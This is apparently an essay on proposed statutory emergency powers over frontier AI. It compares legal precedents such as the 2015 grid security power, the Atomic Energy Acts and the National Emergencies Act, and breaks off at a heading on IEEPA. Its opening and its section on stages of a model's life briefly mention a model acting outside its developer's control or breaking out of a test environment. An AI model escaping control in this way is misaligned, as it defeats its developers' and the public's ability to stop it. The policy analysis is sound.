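# Proposed statutory emergency powers over frontier AI development

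## What an advance emergency power is and how to judge the debate behind it

Statutory emergency powers over frontier AI development let a government stop, restrict or take control of work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, when officials judge that work too dangerous to continue. Such models run chatbots, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Supporters of these powers worry that such a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, or could act outside its developer's control, and that a government would then have no lawful way to make anyone switch it off. Most of the bills proposing these powers are recent, including the FRONTIER Act, which was before the US Congress in 2026. Their precedents go back at least to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress put the production of bomb material under government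 control.

These measures all authorise action in advance. A legislature passes a law before any danger has arisen, and officials may act under it once stated conditions hold, without needing a new law.

An advance emergency power differs from ordinary regulation, which always applies. A food factory, for example, has to meet hygiene rules whether or not anyone has fallen ill. An advance emergency power may go unused for decades, until someone declares that its conditions are met and officials can give orders they couldn't give before. Licensing falls somewhere between the two. Nobody may carry out the licensed activity without a permit, which the issuing authority can usually suspend or revoke.

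An advance emergency power also differs from a president or minister acting without a statute. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills without statutory authority, to head off a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, still the usual starting point for American lawyers, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. An official with an advance authorisation starts from the strong position, so it is important to know what the legislators thought they were authorising.

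### The six parts of a power, in one enacted example

Any advance emergency power must specify six things: what triggers it (the event or condition that must exist first), who decides that the trigger exists, what orders that person may give, how long the orders last, how they can be reviewed, and what the penalty is for disobeying them. Congress enacted a compact example in December 2015 by adding section 215A to the Federal Power Act, the main federal statute on electricity. The text was section 61003 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, titled *Critical Electric Infrastructure Security* (2015).

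A "grid security emergency" triggers the power. The U.S. Code's definition covers two kinds of event. The first is an attack on the grid's electronics through a network or with an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that wrecks circuits), or a solar storm that threatens them. The second is a physical attack on the grid itself. In either case, the event must also significantly harm the reliability of critical parts of the grid. Imminent danger of both the event and the harm is enough, so officials can act before an outage.

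The President must first give the Secretary of Energy a written directive or determination that identifies the emergency. A formal determination that the trigger exists is called a finding. The Secretary then chooses the measures, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". He must consult the industry and the Canadian and Mexican authorities only as far as the urgency allows. The department's procedures, set out in eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), include at least one meeting of an internal emergency council, but the Secretary may use other procedures if he thinks they fit better.

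The Secretary can order any measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability; Congress did not restrict him to a list. His orders can apply to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, and to the bodies that set and enforce reliability standards. They are emergency orders in the full sense because they are binding and need no prior court ruling.

An order expires after 15 days at most. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, and for each renewal the President must again state in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed. Congress set no limit on the number of renewals.

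Review comes after an order is issued. A company under an order can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless he suspends it in his sole discretion. The company can also seek a rehearing and then go to court under the general provisions of the Federal Power Act. The President must promptly tell the relevant committees of Congress what he has determined and why, but he does not need their approval.

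The penalty is set elsewhere in the same Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of certain provisions*, anyone who violates an order made under that part of the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 for each day the violation lasts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, assesses the penalty after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. How this fits with the Secretary's own enforcement power is less clear. When the Energy Department issued its procedures in the Federal Register (2018), it expressly declined to resolve specific questions about its enforcement authority. A company that breaks another rule of the Act because an emergency order required it to is not considered a violator, unless it was grossly negligent.

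The provision therefore narrowly defines when the power can be used but leaves very broad discretion over what can be ordered. That combination is defensible for a power grid, where engineers know fairly well what an attack looks like but cannot predict which lines or generators will matter during one.

### Compute thresholds and the stages of a model's life

Drafters of an AI statute have a harder time defining what it applies to, because a company cannot check before it starts work whether a model will be dangerous. Many laws and bills therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, usually written as FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

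The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Training a standard language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text thus needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to carry systemic risk, and below the 10²⁶ that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for its reporting duties.

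Such a number is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against hardware and electricity records. But it measures the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A model can also perform much better by using extra computation while it is answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

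A threshold is different from a trigger. In most designs, the threshold determines which developers the law covers, and crossing it is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. A law that let officials halt every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no further condition, would be closer to a ban on large models than to an emergency power.

The other choice is the stage of a model's life at which an order can take effect. Officials might stop training by halting a job in a data centre, though the developer would still have the saved copy of the unfinished model and could resume from it. They might stop internal use, where the developer's staff run an unreleased model for testing or to write the company's software. Or they might stop public release. If customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off in minutes, provided it has built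 a shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to stop the model running or close access to it. If the developer has published the model's parameters for download, an order cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

An emergency power that applies only to the release of a model burdens industry the least, but it doesn't cover harm done before release. A model can cause such harm if it breaks out of a test environment or if someone steals a copy from the developer's servers.

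### The case for acting in advance

The familiar argument for an advance emergency power is that legislation is too slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's draft. Leading developers release new models within weeks of one another. A bill that might pass in three years would not help a government that has just learned a model is helping people hack into hospitals.

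I think the better reason to pass emergency powers in advance is that legislatures are likely to write worse laws when they are frightened. The need for speed is a weaker reason, because frightened legislatures can act very fast.

Members of Congress introduced the final text of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, on 23 October of that year, and President Bush signed it three days later. Legislators who write an emergency power in a quiet year can at least debate its trigger and time limit. If they write none, officials in a crisis will probably act anyway, either by stretching an old statute or by acting without one, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

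Advance notice also lets companies build the means to comply and lets officials rehearse with them. When the Energy Department issued the procedures for its emergency power over the grid, for example, it promised exercises with the electricity industry. But passing a law doesn't guarantee readiness. Congress had given the department 180 days to write those procedures, until the start of June 2016. The department published a proposal that December and the final rule on 10 January 2018, about nineteen months late.

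### The case against

Critics of advance powers say that the trigger will be vague, that officials will abuse it, and that legislators are consenting to uses they cannot foresee. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an older power related to the grid power, supports each of these criticisms to some degree. It dates from 1935 and lets the Energy Department order temporary changes to how the electricity system runs in an emergency. The trigger is open-ended because the emergency can arise from a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes".

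For a long time this did little harm. *Federal Power Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 39 events since 2000 for which the department used the power, 23 of them storms, heat waves and other weather. One order in 2023 ran for four hours on each of two days.

Then in May 2025 the department ordered a Michigan utility to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant open, about a week before the plant was due to retire. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, the department had never before issued such an order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. State and federal regulators had already concluded that the grid did not need the plant. Similar orders followed for six other plants. According to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*, the department has issued more orders and extensions since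 that May than in any comparable period in two decades.

The Campbell order followed a "national energy emergency" that President Trump had declared on his first day back in office. Its stated grounds, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) recounts, included "high energy prices", which come and go in any economy. In defending the order, the department also cited the electricity that data centres would need, which Congress did not have in mind in 1935.

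On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the department had exceeded its authority (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The judges limited the power to grid risks that require an immediate response from the department in particular, and left planned plant retirements to state regulators. According to a line quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026), the department's reading of "emergency" invites "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute".

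A defender of advance powers can fairly answer that the check worked, but the ruling came nearly sixteen months after the first order, which the department had renewed several times. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’* puts the cost of keeping the plant open until then at $259 million, and the ruling did not force the plant to close immediately. A developer that won its case sixteen months after an order to stop training would gain little, because competitors would have passed its model long before.

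A tighter trigger would largely solve this problem for electricity. Nobody could plausibly describe the planned closure of a coal plant as a physical attack or a solar storm, so section 215A could not have been used to stop one. It is less clear that a tighter trigger would work for AI, because the evidence of danger may be a test result that experts interpret in opposite ways, and the worst case may be one that no drafter has thought of. A narrow list of triggers could miss that case, while a phrase such as "serious risk to public safety" could cover almost anything. The Energy Department faced a smaller version of this problem when commenters asked it to restrict its use of the 2015 power, for instance by having an industry council vet orders first. It refused, citing the need for flexibility.

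The main disagreement seems to be over whether the danger can be described in advance. People who think it can will mostly favour a narrow power. The others must either do without a power or trust officials with a broad one, which then has to be limited in other ways, above all by how long an order lasts and who must agree to renew it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman made the best-known proposal of that kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. He would let the executive act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, renewal would require larger majorities of the legislature, starting at 60 per cent for the next two months, then 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every further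 renewal. In a chamber of 100 members, 21 could eventually end the emergency by refusing to vote for renewal.

He had a partial model in South Africa's constitution, under which a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a majority the first time and by 60 per cent after that. The important feature of both is that the power ends if legislators do nothing, whereas section 215A lets the President and the Secretary keep renewing every 15 days without any action by legislators.

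The scheme fits AI imperfectly. Ackerman assumed that the shock of an attack fades and that normal government can then resume. But a dangerous model does not become safer just because six months have passed, and a minority of 21 could free its developer to carry on. He would presumably answer that an emergency order is meant to give the legislature time, and that if it still wants the restriction after six months, it should pass an ordinary law. That is reasonable if the legislature can pass one that quickly.

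### Measuring the debate

How well a power is drafted is a separate question from whether it was publicly debated. Readers can largely answer the second question from the public record, where six things are worth looking for.

- Public consultation: whether anyone outside government could comment on the text, and whether they could do so before the decision or only afterwards.
- Hearing days and witnesses, counting only hearings that dealt with the emergency power, and noting who was missing from the witness list.
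- Recorded votes on the emergency clause itself. A vote on a large bill that happens to contain the clause is weak evidence of what members thought about it.
- Time from introduction to decision, starting from the day the clause first appeared in a public text.
- Facts withheld from legislators, whether because officials classified them or because companies kept them confidential.
- The legislature's say after officials use the power, which can run from a veto or a compulsory vote down to a letter informing a committee.

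The 2015 grid power shows why the details of a bill's history matter. H.R. 22, which became the transportation act, was introduced in January 2015 as a bill on veterans' health coverage, so its introduction date doesn't show how long anyone considered the electricity provisions. In December, the House passed the final version 359 to 65 and the Senate passed it 83 to 16. Because those votes covered the whole package of roads, railways and much else, they don't show how many members supported the grid power or knew it was there.

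The Energy Department held a public consultation on procedures, but only a year after Congress had voted. The department named thirteen commenters, most of them utilities, industry associations and grid bodies, along with a state regulator and an association of state energy officials. The section does better on withheld facts, because Congress specified that nothing in it authorises anyone to keep information from Congress. After the power is used, the committees get notice and the President's reasons, but if they object, their remedy is to pass another law.

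## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress debated the control of atomic energy far more openly than it later debated the power over the electric grid. Between October 1945 and July 1946, committees in both chambers took evidence on two rival bills. Physicists who had built the bomb lobbied against the first, and President Truman dropped it in favour of the second. He signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act put a civilian commission in charge of the whole American atomic programme. The commission owned all bomb material and largely controlled who could work with it and what they could publish.

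Advocates of strong public control over AI often cite the Act as a case of a democracy deliberately taking charge of a dangerous technology. The comparison has some basis, because Congress tried legal tools in 1946 that AI proposals now reuse, such as revocable licences. But the government already owned the technology in 1946, and legislators voted without knowing much of what officials knew about it.

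### The May-Johnson bill

Officials began planning the law while the bomb was still secret. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, drew up a proposal for postwar control with their colleague Irvin Stewart. Two War Department lawyers later turned it into a draft bill. The Interim Committee, a secret group advising on atomic policy, reviewed that draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the first test explosion and eighteen days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Almost no members of Congress could have had a view on the draft, because they did not know the bomb existed.

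The lawyers wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. Part-time commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. A full-time administrator would do the daily work, and both he and his deputy could be serving military officers.

Representative Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945. Truman wanted it passed quickly, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. May opened hearings on 9 October. Bush and Conant testified in favour, as did General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had directed the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. They argued that only government control could prevent misuse and that the commission needed sweeping powers to exercise that control.

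May planned to finish the hearings in one day. After protests, he allowed a second day, 18 October, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others spoke against the bill. The printed record, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), is 141 pages long.

Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had enriched its uranium, opposed it. They feared that officers in the two full-time posts would dominate the part-time commissioners. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, they also thought that scientists should be free to exchange information again now that the war was over. The penalties for breaching security, which included ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, alarmed people who normally published their results.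 Time magazine described a succession of scientists objecting to the security provisions before congressional committees, while others took their case to the press.

May's committee approved a revised version, H.R. 4566, despite their campaign. The committee's report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), includes the views of the members who dissented. The bill got no further. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican from Michigan, had held up the companion bill, and late in 1945 Truman withdrew his support.

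### McMahon's committee

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. Its eleven members included Vandenberg and the rival bill's sponsor, Johnson. Edward Condon, a physicist, was its scientific adviser, and James Newman, a lawyer, was its special assistant.

The committee heard testimony on atomic energy for more than three weeks before McMahon introduced his bill. Its first volume of testimony (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945) opens on 27 November. Ten of the eleven senators attended on 28 November, and six attended on 6 December, when the committee heard Philip Morrison, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project had designed the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* recounts that hearings continued daily until 20 December, the day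 McMahon introduced S. 1717.

His bill provided for five full-time civilian commissioners and initially left scientific research fairly free. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the armed forces had too small a role. He also expected more eminent people to serve if the job were part-time.

A second round of hearings dealt with the bill's text. The committee's *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946) covers 22 and 23 January, and two further volumes cover 25 January to 27 February and 4 and 8 April. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* of 1 February, Truman (1946) praised the hearings as "in keeping with democratic tradition" and asked for a law "with utmost speed", much as he had for May's bill four months earlier.

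The committee had worked out the structure of the commission in fairly calm conditions before a spy scandal broke. On 16 February newspapers reported that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and that Canada had made arrests. McMahon called a closed session with the Secretary of State, the director of the FBI and Groves, who told the senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. During the scare, the more conservative members set about toughening the bill, and the committee rewrote the secrecy rules. A section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

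In March Vandenberg proposed a formal role for the armed forces. As first drafted, his amendment would have let military representatives examine anything they thought bore on the nation's defence and security, which could have covered nearly all the commission's work. After public protests the committee narrowed it to military applications. Under the final version, the commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of officers on such matters, and the officers decided which matters those were. If the liaison committee objected to something the commission did, it could complain to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the President for a final decision.

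McMahon (1946) reported the bill to the Senate in *Atomic energy act of 1946* on 19 April. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June without dissent, so there is no record of where individual senators stood on any of its powers. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Power*, a newspaper dispatch from Washington, reported that the bill "establishes a Government monopoly".

### The House and the final text

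The bill then went to May's House Military Affairs Committee, which held hearings between 11 and 26 June and published them as *Atomic energy* (1946). May (1946) submitted the committee's report, *Atomic energy act of 1946*, on 10 July. Three days later the Rules Committee cleared the bill for floor debate with Sabath's *Consideration of S. 1717* (1946).

House members voted on individual provisions of the bill. On 19 July they voted 99 to 94 to remove a Senate provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other nations. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that the provision amounted to an advance promise to give industrial secrets away, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946). Fewer than half of the 435 members took part in that vote. The House passed the whole bill the next day by 265 to 79.

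The House version reserved one seat on the commission for the military. In negotiations between the two chambers, the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on a wholly civilian commission and the House gave way, according to Time. May (1946) filed the agreed text, *Atomic energy act of 1946*, on 25 July, and both chambers accepted it on 26 July, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) records. The law carried the death penalty, and members who had not taken part in the negotiations had about a day to read its final wording.

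### Ownership first, licences second

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* left private industry much less room than a licensing law usually does. All "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything similar, became the property of the Atomic Energy Commission. Former owners received compensation, and anyone dissatisfied with the amount received half of it immediately and could sue for more. After sixty days, nobody could possess the material without the Commission's permission, and Americans could not help produce it abroad.

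The Act also required the Commission to own every plant that made fissionable material, except research facilities too small, in the Commission's opinion, to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A compute threshold for AI serves a similar purpose, but the 1946 exception had a firmer basis because physicists knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needed, while nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous.

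The Act let the Atomic Energy Commission extend the definition of "fissionable material" to any other material that it determined could release substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. This gave officials discretion over what the law covered, but tied that discretion to a physical property that outside experts could check. An AI statute that let officials add "other dangerous capabilities" to a list would give them far more freedom, unless it also specified a test for danger.

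Anyone using fissionable material or atomic energy for industrial purposes needed a licence, although the Commission could distribute material for research and medical therapy without one. Each licence ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke it at any time under procedures it wrote itself. Apart from small-scale research, no licence could cover an activity that produced new fissionable material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so a private company could not get a licence for an ordinary nuclear power station. Newman, the committee's assistant, later described the field as an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy.

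### Restricted data

The Act's secrecy rules were broader than its ownership rules. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using it to generate power, except data that the Commission determined could be published safely. Under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, this information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, inside or outside government, until the Commission released it. Most secrecy rules apply only after an official decides to classify a document.

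The scientists had defeated the May-Johnson bill partly because of its penalties, but the law that passed instead allowed execution. Its penalties depended on intent. Someone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to help a foreign nation, the maximum was twenty years. Someone who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death, but only if a jury recommended it.

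The Act also barred any exchange of information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Congress therefore held the trigger, though it was one for relaxing a control. Officials could not open the exchange on their own judgment.

Legislators were worried about Soviet spies when they wrote the Act's secrecy doctrine in 1946, but officials were still using it 33 years later, against a journalist. In March 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case that September, after similar material had appeared elsewhere.

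### What Congress kept for itself

Section 7 gave Congress a say over the first industrial uses of atomic energy by imposing a waiting period. Once the Commission judged that a non-military use had become practical, it had to report the facts about that use and its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress with his recommendations. The Commission could not license the use until Congress had had the report for ninety days.

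The waiting period counted only days when Congress was in session, excluding any adjournment of more than three days by either chamber. Congress adjourned on 2 August 1946 and did not meet again until 3 January 1947. If a report had been filed on the day Truman signed the Act, no licence could have been issued until about the start of April 1947.

This rule gave legislators ninety days to act, but they could stop the Commission only by passing a law, which the President could veto. If they did nothing, the Commission could go ahead. Ackerman's scheme has the opposite default, since an emergency power lapses unless legislators keep voting for it. A waiting period suits a decision to permit something, because a few months' delay usually does little harm, but it would defeat the purpose of an order to halt a dangerous activity.

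The rule also depended on the Commission being willing to declare a use practical, and officials can avoid a trigger they control. When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, it opened nuclear power to private companies but still required a finding of "practical value" before the Commission could issue ordinary commercial licences. The Commission never made that finding. It kept licensing power stations as research and development instead, which also spared their owners an antitrust review. In September 1970 the House voted 345 to 0 to abolish the requirement, according to Voteview's *91st Congress, House, Vote 361* (1970).

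The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a more durable check. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All atomic energy bills went to the committee, which could also compel witnesses to testify and hire its own experts. Few congressional committees have had as much power over an agency.

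The drawback of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was that knowledge stayed with its 18 members, while the other 513 members of Congress relied on what the committee chose to tell them. The committee did much of its work in secret, and its members developed a stake in the programme they supervised. Congress abolished it in 1977. Because companies hold much of the relevant evidence on AI, a committee with these powers would probably learn more than the committees that receive notices under the grid law. Whether its members would stay independent of the companies is harder to predict.

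### Stopping work under the 1946 and 1954 Acts

Congress replaced most of the 1946 arrangements with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which remains in force with amendments up to July 2024. Its Section 108 is closer to an emergency power than anything in the 1946 Act. Once Congress has declared war or a national emergency, the regulator may suspend any licence if it judges that the common defence and security require it. It may also take back nuclear material, or enter a licensed plant and run it, with compensation for any damage.

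The two Acts therefore offered officials several ways to stop someone's work, with quite different conditions:

| Power | What must be true first | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling material (1946, section 5) | The holder cannot or does not meet safety standards, breaks the rules, or uses the material for an undisclosed purpose | The Commission, which must then recall it | Court review of the decision |
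| Revoking a licence (1946, section 7) | No condition in the statute | The Commission | Court review of the decision |
| Injunction (1946, section 16) | Someone has violated the Act or is about to | A court, at the Commission's request | The court must rule first |
| Suspending licences in an emergency (1954, section 108) | Congress has declared war or a national emergency | The regulator, which must judge suspension necessary | Congress must act first |

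Of these, section 108 gives elected legislators the most control, since no official can start the process. It may also be the least usable, because Congress last declared war in June 1942 and has generally left declaring national emergencies to presidents since the Second World War. No regulator appears ever to have used the section.

Section 108's requirement for a congressional declaration has mattered little for nuclear safety, because regulators have ordinary powers over the plants they license. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down without needing a declaration from Congress, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. If Congress copied section 108 into an AI law without also licensing developers, regulators would have only the emergency power,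 and they could not use it until both chambers had voted.

Congress can act quickly when a threat is obvious to everyone, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But if the first sign of a dangerous model is a disputed test result, members of Congress are more likely to ask for a briefing than to declare an emergency.

The 1954 votes do not show how carefully legislators considered any of this. The House passed the bill 231 to 154 and the Senate 57 to 28, both less than a month after its introduction in the House, and legislators argued mainly about public versus private control of electricity.

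### How well the precedent fits

Only part of the 1946 Act was advance authorisation. The most urgent question for Congress was whether soldiers or civilians would run an existing weapons programme, whose bombs had already killed well over 100,000 people in two cities. The Act did look ahead by setting rules for private atomic industry before there was any, when companies had not yet built reactors and so had little to lose from a ban on owning them.

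Government ownership made it easy to transfer the atomic program to the new Atomic Energy Commission. The President only had to direct the army's Manhattan District and other agencies to hand over their plants, materials, patents and contracts, and the Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Frontier models belong to private companies with shareholders and customers. A government that wanted the same control over them would have to take over working businesses and pay for them, and it would face opposition that nobody in 1946 could have mounted.

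Plutonium was also easier to control physically than a trained AI model is. The Commission could weigh it, guard it and recall it from a careless laboratory, and making more required a plant the size of a small town. A trained model is a file that can be easily copied. Controlling computer chips is closer to controlling plutonium, because inspectors can count them, but chips have many harmless uses and the government did not make them.

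Admirers of the Act have considerable evidence that the debate over it was real. EBSCO's overview credits scientists and journalists with persuading Congress to hold careful hearings when officials had expected quick passage. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how physicists became political activists to stop May's bill. They changed the outcome, which is better evidence of a real debate than the number of pages printed. If Congress had followed the October 1945 timetable, it would have held two days of House hearings and then passed a law written largely in secret.

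The political scientist Robert Dahl was much more critical of what followed, arguing in 1953 that secrecy had left atomic policy to a small circle of officials and committee members, largely beyond ordinary democratic control. He criticised how the system operated more than the hearings that produced it, but Congress had created that system, and critics had warned about its secrecy in advance.

Legislators settled who would make nuclear weapons and who would hold them, but the Act "does not formalize anything related to the use of the weapons", according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Ten months of debate, which drew in much of the scientific profession, produced no rule on who could order a nuclear attack.

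The standard history of the episode, *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), also warrants some caution. Hewlett and Anderson had access to classified files that outside scholars could not see, which makes the book hard to replace. But Richard Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian, and by his account its officials could modify the text.

Legislators voted without key information, which is the clearest evidence that the debate was narrow. Members of Congress did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, which was about nine in mid-1946. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set terms for working together on the bomb. British scientists had helped build it, but the new secrecy rules shut their government out. Britain went on to develop its own weapon, and in 1952 McMahon told Churchill that there would have been no McMahon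 Act if the senators had seen the agreement.

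## National emergency declarations and the failed internet shutdown bill

An American president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has already written into law. Congress tried to restrain this practice with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Presidents have since applied IEEPA to the parts of the AI industry that deal with foreigners. In 2010 three senators proposed a narrower emergency power for responding to attacks on computer networks. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and the proposal never became law, although a much older and cruder shutdown power was already in force.

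### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee to find out what a declared emergency allowed a president to do. It found that four old emergencies were still in effect, including one over the bank failures of 1933 and one Truman had declared over Korea in December 1950. It also found more than 450 emergency powers, which presidents had used unchecked for over thirty years, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 118-316* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* recounts that some presidents had confined their proclamations to one field of policy, while others had set no limits. In 1968 President Johnson used the Korean emergency to restrict American companies' investments abroad, long after the fighting had stopped.

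The 1976 Act ended the powers that rested on those old emergencies, but only after two years. According to a summary in the Ford Library, the delay was meant to allow time to pass permanent laws where needed.

The National Emergencies Act governs how a president activates powers that Congress has placed in other laws. It does not itself give him power to stop or seize anything. He declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress, publishes it, and names the provisions that he or his officials will use. Those provisions then come into effect. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has counted 148 such powers, ranging from closing the borders to taking over communications channels. Presidents have never used nearly 70 per cent of them.

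Congress did not define a national emergency. As LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains, legislators left the president free to declare one and tried to make it easier for Congress to end it. The president's declaration is therefore enough to trigger emergency powers, unless the statute he wants to use adds a condition.

A national emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress, according to the text reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The president alone can prevent this sunset. Presidents have used annual notices to continue the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 ever since.

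Congress also directed each chamber to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on ending an emergency. That wording does not require a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, and neither chamber held one until 2019.

### How *Chadha* changed the number of votes needed

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. Legislators had set few limits on what a president could declare an emergency, so this legislative veto was their main protection against abuse.

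Congress lost the power to end emergencies by concurrent resolution in June 1983 because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and officials had decided to let him stay. The House alone passed a resolution overriding them, as immigration law then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change people's legal position only if both chambers agreed and the president had the chance to sign or veto the result. The reasoning also applied to concurrent resolutions ending emergencies, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

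Before 1983, 218 members of a full House and 51 senators could end an emergency. Since 1985, ending one over the president's veto has taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going indefinitely. Under Bruce Ackerman's scheme, which requires increasingly large majorities to extend an emergency, 21 members out of 100 could eventually end one.

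In 2019, after Congress refused him money for a border wall, President Trump declared a national emergency and redirected military construction funds to the wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes needed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

Even a quick vote depends on the majority in each chamber. A committee is supposed to report a termination resolution within 15 calendar days, and the chamber is supposed to vote within three more days unless it decides otherwise. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end one of Trump's tariff emergencies, so the 15-day deadline could not expire during that session.

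After *Chadha*, the obvious fix is to make an emergency lapse unless Congress approves it. A president who wants the emergency to continue has no reason to veto an approving resolution, so a simple majority in either chamber can end it by withholding approval. Senator Rand Paul's 2024 REPUBLIC Act would have done this. A declaration would have expired after 30 days without approval, and the president could not have declared another on the same facts for the rest of his term. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs voted 13 to 1 for the bill but printed its report only two weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed. A House bill in the current U.S. Congress would let a declaration run without approval for 20 days on which each chamber is sitting.

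To get that far, the senators had exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, which accounted for 40 of the 43 then in force. Those emergencies would have stayed under the old procedure, and the new rule would have applied to powers that presidents seldom use.

Some emergency planning is also hidden from Congress. Presidents keep draft orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready for a catastrophe. Papers from the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years describe drafts for detaining "dangerous persons" and censoring the press. The contents of later drafts are secret. If officials have prepared one for AI, most members of Congress would have no way to know.

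### How IEEPA works

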